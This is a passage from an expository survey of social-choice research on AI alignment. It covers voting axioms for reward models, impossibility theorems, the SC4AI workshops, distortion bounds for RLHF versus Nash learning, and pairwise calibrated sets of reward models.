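The full rankings make the negative theorem stronger, and the repaired rule needs only the unanimous preferences and what each majority prefers. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from a sample, though strict unanimity is hard to establish that way because one unsampled dissenter is enough to break it. Another option is to fit a model to each voter and use it to predict the missing preferences, as the food donation system did.

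The difference in goals is more serious. Dai and Fleisig argue that some axioms have no clear meaning when the aim is to score responses rather than pick a winner. One example is the requirement that an option that a majority ranks first wins. Ge and colleagues count meeting this requirement among the advantages of their repaired rule.

Dai and Fleisig also restate unanimity so that it covers unseen responses and can be limited to cases where every voter's preference exceeds some margin. Each voter in the worked example prefers c′ to c by just 0.005, so with a margin of 0.01 the fit would not violate the axiom. Anyone who finds the counterexample contrived can adopt this version, but they must then justify the size of the margin.

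### Are preferences the right input?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by Bradley–Terry and the repaired rule, that an AI system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that we can't tell whether a preference is acceptable from the preference alone. Training data also mixes different kinds of judgment. Someone who says which answer is less harmful is applying a particular norm, not reporting which answer they would choose all things considered.

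They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. On this view, even a unanimous preference can be the wrong basis for a reward. If every annotator prefers a flattering answer to an honest one, Pareto optimality requires a higher reward for the flattering answer, while the standards for a good assistant might require the opposite.

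This is a strong objection to treating the axioms as sufficient for a good reward function, but collective decisions are still needed because people also disagree about standards. Halpern and colleagues make this point about constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles guides training. They argue that someone must combine different people's views to write the principles, and someone must settle conflicts between them.

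Hollender and Kraiczy show how the axioms could apply after such a negotiation. They treat the principles as voters. If one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a reward model that scores the first one lower is wrong by the standards its developers chose. Unanimity is also far more likely among three principles than among thousands of people. Pareto optimality is easier to defend here than in the setting for which Ge and colleagues introduced it.

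### Procaccia's own test for an axiom

Procaccia had set a different standard for axioms five years before the paper with Ge. In *Axioms Should Explain Solutions* (2019), he wanted axioms to help explain a decision to the people it affects. He complained that theorists usually formulate them to persuade whoever chooses the system.

Procaccia's model was Spliddit, his fair division website. When it divides rent, each housemate can see that nobody else's room would have been a better deal for them. In one of his examples, a tenant pays $290 for a room they value at $535, a gain of $245. The second-floor room would have given them the same gain, and the basement would have cost $490 more than it was worth to them.

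He thought voting fell short of this standard. Many of its axioms compare the actual election with an imaginary one, so they cannot easily explain a particular result. The Condorcet criterion can, but only when some option beats every rival.

The two axioms in the 2024 paper do fairly well by this test. "Everyone preferred this response" is a good explanation, and so is "most people agreed with this ranking on every pair", when such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. But Ge and colleagues write for researchers and engineers and do not propose showing explanations to annotators or users. They use axioms mainly in the way Procaccia had criticised.

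Procaccia did study explanation elsewhere. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues proved in *Explainable Voting* that axioms can justify any Borda count result in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of options. That may be manageable for a committee choosing among five papers, but a thousand candidate responses could require something like a million steps.

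## The workshops and papers of 2023 and 2024, and what former students did next

Ge and colleagues started work on the axioms paper in September 2023, and the nine concurrent papers they acknowledge soon began to appear. In October, Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied two impossibility theorems to RLHF. The first, Kenneth Arrow's, shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to what voters think of a third, produce a consistent order, and avoid giving one person all the power. Borda count fails the second requirement, which is why removing green changed the winner in the colours example.

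Mishra concluded that no voting rule is uniquely correct for RLHF and sensibly recommended that developers disclose the rule they use. But Arrow's theorem shows only that every rule violates some desirable axiom, not that all violations are equally bad, so researchers can still ask which axioms matter most, as Ge and colleagues did.

The other theorem, by Amartya Sen, shows that if at least two people each have the final say over a matter private to them, no rule can always honour those decisions as well as every unanimous preference. Mishra inferred that a model trained for everyone must override some users' private ethical preferences, and recommended models for narrower groups.

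Mishra's example does not produce this conflict. Two annotators rank three outputs, which call a political party fascist (1), deny that it is fascist (2) or stay neutral (3). One ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. Output 2 is consistent with both private choices, and no unanimous preference rules it out because the second annotator ranks it first. The conflict would appear if the second annotator ranked them 1, 2, 3.

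### The Berkeley workshop and its position paper

The workshop Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI) met at UC Berkeley on 6–8 December 2023. Its organisers were Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday. The event's page, *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2023*, lists 27 participants, including Gölz and Haghtalab but not Procaccia. By then, his group had been working on the axioms paper for about three months.

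The workshop led to a position paper by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Nine of its twelve authors had attended, and none was a former student or postdoc of Procaccia's. They illustrate why the choice of voting rule matters with 23 voters and three options:

- 4 voters rank A, B, C.
- 4 voters rank A, C, B.
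- 9 voters rank B, C, A.
- 4 voters rank C, A, B.
- 2 voters rank C, B, A.

Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which here resolves a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, elects B.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest several ways to make this choice explicit in training. Developers could have a jury rank the responses to each prompt, then combine the rankings with a stated voting rule before fitting a reward model. Alternatively, they could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, then combine the predictions for a representative sample of the population. They could even hold a simulated vote each time a user enters a prompt.

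The last two proposals closely resemble virtual democracy, but Conitzer and colleagues compare their simulated decisions to work by other groups. They cite the Moral Machine voting paper only as an example of recruiting people through a purpose-built platform, and they do not cite the food donation system. They cite other work by Procaccia's circle for particular tools. A paper by Halpern, Procaccia and others deals with voters who rank only some of the options, and *Generative Social Choice*, by Gölz, Procaccia and others, supports the idea of learning from answers that people write themselves.

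Others connected Flanigan's work to alignment through the question of who should give feedback. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, and cite a 2021 paper by Flanigan, Gölz, Procaccia and two co-authors that was not about AI. Its method selects panels that match the population on chosen characteristics, while keeping volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible. A developer could recruit annotators the same way. This addresses Baum's question about standing more directly than a new voting rule would, although someone must still define the population and choose the characteristics.

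The position paper may also have influenced Procaccia. It argues that near-duplicate responses are likely to be common in chatbots and that Borda count handles them badly. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang released their clone-robust training method the following year. The timing fits, but the problem of clones was already well known in voting theory.

### The workshop series

SC4AI met again in Santiago de Compostela on 19–20 October 2024. The day before it opened, Heitzig reported about 40 registered participants (*Save the date 19+20 October*, 2024). The next meeting took place in Detroit in May 2025, and the philosopher Eric Pacuit joined the organisers (SC4AI, *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2025*).

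Procaccia's circle was more visible at the Paris meeting on 26 February 2026. The *Preliminary Programme for Thursday February 26* lists six talks, including one by Procaccia and eight co-authors on applying social choice when a language model generates its answers, and one by Shah and two co-authors on fairness in clustering. Hollender and Kraiczy presented their follow-up to the axioms paper. Haghtalab and Gölz were both on the programme of the *Bellairs Workshop on Social Choice and Learning* (2026) that May, where Gölz's subject was distortion.

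### Why comparisons hide how much people care

An alignment method can also be judged by its distortion, which measures how much users could lose, rather than by whether it satisfies an axiom. Suppose each user values each response at some number between 0 and 1, called its utility. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the achievable average utility.

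Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the concept for elections in 2006. The results there were bleak, because a ranking shows which option a voter prefers but not by how much. Borda count has infinite distortion in that setting. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtained better results by assuming that people choose somewhat randomly. Each user follows their own Bradley–Terry model and prefers y to z with probability

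σ(β·(u(y) − u(z))).

Here σ is the same function as in the six-response example, u is the user's utility, and β, the sharpness, determines how reliably the user picks the better response. People with strong preferences choose more consistently, so the data contain some information about how strong their preferences are. An earlier result by Ioannis Caragiannis and Procaccia helped inspire this approach. They showed that if people voted for each option with a probability equal to its utility, counting votes would reveal which option had the highest total utility.

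Bradley–Terry choices are less informative, because σ flattens out as preferences get stronger. Suppose the sharpness is 4. Compared with z, response y is better by 1 for 32.4% of users and worse by 0.25 for the other 67.6%. The first group picks y 98.2% of the time and the second picks it 26.9% of the time, so overall

0.324 × 0.982 + 0.676 × 0.269 ≈ 0.50.

The comparisons look the same as if nobody cared which response they got, yet choosing y raises average utility by 0.324 × 1 − 0.676 × 0.25 = 0.155. The first group's preference is four times as strong as the second's, but it moves their choices only about twice as far from 50%.

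To turn this into a limit on every method, Gölz and colleagues hide one such response among many ordinary ones. Every pair splits 50–50, so a method with one comparison per user can only guess which response is special. They prove that no method can then guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

For a sharpness of 4, D is about 2.07. If a user picks the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, the sharpness is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34. More comparisons per user could in principle help, but the same limit applies to any rule that gives little weight to an option that loses every majority contest. Most respected voting rules give such an option little weight.

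### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

One voting rule, maximal lotteries, achieves this limit exactly. It gives each option a probability, such that no other option or mixture of options beats the lottery on average in head-to-head votes. If one option wins all its majority contests, the lottery always picks it, so it picks blue in the colours example. The 23 voters above have a majority cycle in which A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The lottery picks B with probability 7/11, A with probability 3/11 and C, the Borda winner, with probability 1/11.

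Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which applies the same idea to language models. Two versions of the language model compete to produce the response that people would prefer, and training continues towards a point where neither can do better by changing. The method does not use a reward model.

At that point, the trained model wins at least half the time on average against any permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that this rival's average utility can therefore be at most D(β) times the model's. D(β) is the steepest slope of σ, which is 1/4, divided by its average slope between 0 and β, which is (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. Their proof for RLHF uses this step twice, so the guarantee is weaker.

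| | No limit on drift from the base model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At most D(β)²; at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | D(β), or about β/2 when β is large | D(β) |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | D(β) | D(β) |

With a sharpness of 4.6 and no limit on drift, Nash learning therefore guarantees about 43% of the best achievable average utility, and RLHF guarantees at least 18%.

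The limit on drift matters because it can restrict RLHF to responses whose rewards are inaccurate. A small version of Gölz and colleagues' construction has three responses and a sharpness of 4. Of the users, 93% value c at 1, a at 0.25 and b at 0, while the other 7% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The base model almost never produces c, and the limit on drift keeps c rare, so the choice is effectively between a and b. Average utility is 0.23 for a and 0.07 for b.

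If almost all the comparisons in the data are against c, RLHF gives b a higher reward than a, because b beats c 8.5% of the time and a beats c only 7.9%. The few people who support b nearly always choose it over c. Training then shifts the model towards b. Nash learning favours a, because a wins 68% of direct comparisons with b. With a sharpness of 10, the same kind of construction can make the better response more than 600 times as valuable as the one RLHF favours.

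This failure requires a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the base model produces. Developers often have people compare the model's own responses, which makes such a mismatch less likely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can be when the two match, though it can still reach about β. They also show that the distortion has no upper limit if developers choose the two responses in each pair in a correlated way.

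Average utility is also a limited goal, since a high average can hide large losses for some people. Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Other researchers have shown that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to pursue more egalitarian goals.

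### How the idea of distortion spread

In the distortion paper, two of Procaccia's former students applied a concept he had helped to create to a new problem. He is not an author, so the paper is better evidence of his influence than a joint project would be. But Dai and Fleisig, who were not his students, had already proposed applying distortion to RLHF in 2024.

Other former trainees worked on distortion in voting. Flanigan and Procaccia studied voters who care partly about the public good. Halpern and Micha co-wrote a 2024 paper on distortion with limited comparisons, which gave alignment as a motivation.

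Shah's connection to alignment is looser. His work may be useful to alignment researchers, but he does not specialize in the field. He has co-written a survey of distortion, and a paper with Kahng, Peters and Soroush Ebadian on distortion and proportional fairness. Gölz and colleagues suggest that paper as a possible starting point for measuring fairness in alignment. Shah's contribution to the Paris workshop was on clustering, and in 2026 he and Procaccia co-wrote a paper on bridging, the search for common ground between opposing groups.

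Procaccia has since worked on the same themes as his former students. Gölz and colleagues pointed out that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, relies on a Bradley–Terry fit, and asked whether maximal lotteries would be more accurate. In 2026 Procaccia co-wrote a paper with Halpern on evaluating AI with maximal lotteries and another with Haghtalab on leaderboards.

He also helped to write *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), in which alignment is judged by welfare. It builds on both the axioms paper and the distortion paper. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, and measure how much each person gains compared with a model that chooses at random. Total gain is highest when the model always follows the average of everyone's weights. Feffer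 and colleagues' objection to averaging applies here too, but Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group.

### Several reward models instead of one

All the methods above produce one model for everyone. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and a colleague, proposes training several reward models, each with a weight, and then a separate language model for each. The set of reward models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

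In the colours example, two reward models would be enough. One ranks blue, red, green and has a weight of 60%, and the other ranks red, green, blue and has a weight of 40%. Developers could show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. The last option would give the minority's preferred answer 40% of the time.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even for one prompt with complete data. But an approximately calibrated set can be small. If we could pick k annotators at random and use their true reward functions, the expected squared error on a pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 annotators, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points, regardless of the population's size.

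In practice nobody can observe those functions, so the researchers build the set one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each response, instead of on the majority's choice.
2. Calculate the difference between the true shares and the current set's predictions.
3. Train another reward model on that difference, add it to the set and adjust all the weights.
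4. Repeat until the error on new data stops falling.

They tested this method with Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, on four datasets with several judgments per pair. The judgments came from human annotators in three datasets and from other models in the fourth. On new prompts, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single ranking of the responses could achieve. The improvement levelled off at around six reward models. The reward models also ranked new responses differently from one another, though less so on the dataset of Reddit summaries.

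This benchmark is easier to beat than it may seem, because reward models can beat it on some pairs without representing anyone's views sensibly. In the most divided dataset, 63% of annotators agree with the majority on average. On a pair with that split, a single ranking effectively predicts 100% or 0%, so its squared error is at least 0.37², or about 0.137. Two equally weighted reward models that rank everything in opposite orders would predict 50%, for a squared error of about 0.017.

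Halpern and colleagues address the risk of including extreme reward models by proving that removing outliers has a limited effect on calibration, but this guarantee is of little use when people disagree a lot. A reward model counts as an outlier only if its rate of disagreement with annotators exceeds twice that of the best possible model, plus a margin that depends on the calibration error. In the most divided dataset, the best possible model disagrees with annotators 37% of the time. With a calibration error of 0.01, the threshold would be above 100%, so no reward model could count as an outlier.

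The reward models also need not correspond to real groups of people, because many different populations would produce the same pairwise shares. Matching those shares does not ensure that the set of models reflects how many people would rank a response first among three or more. To find that out, researchers would have to ask annotators to rank responses or choose their favourite from more than two. For some sensitive topics, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than reflecting the spread of opinion.
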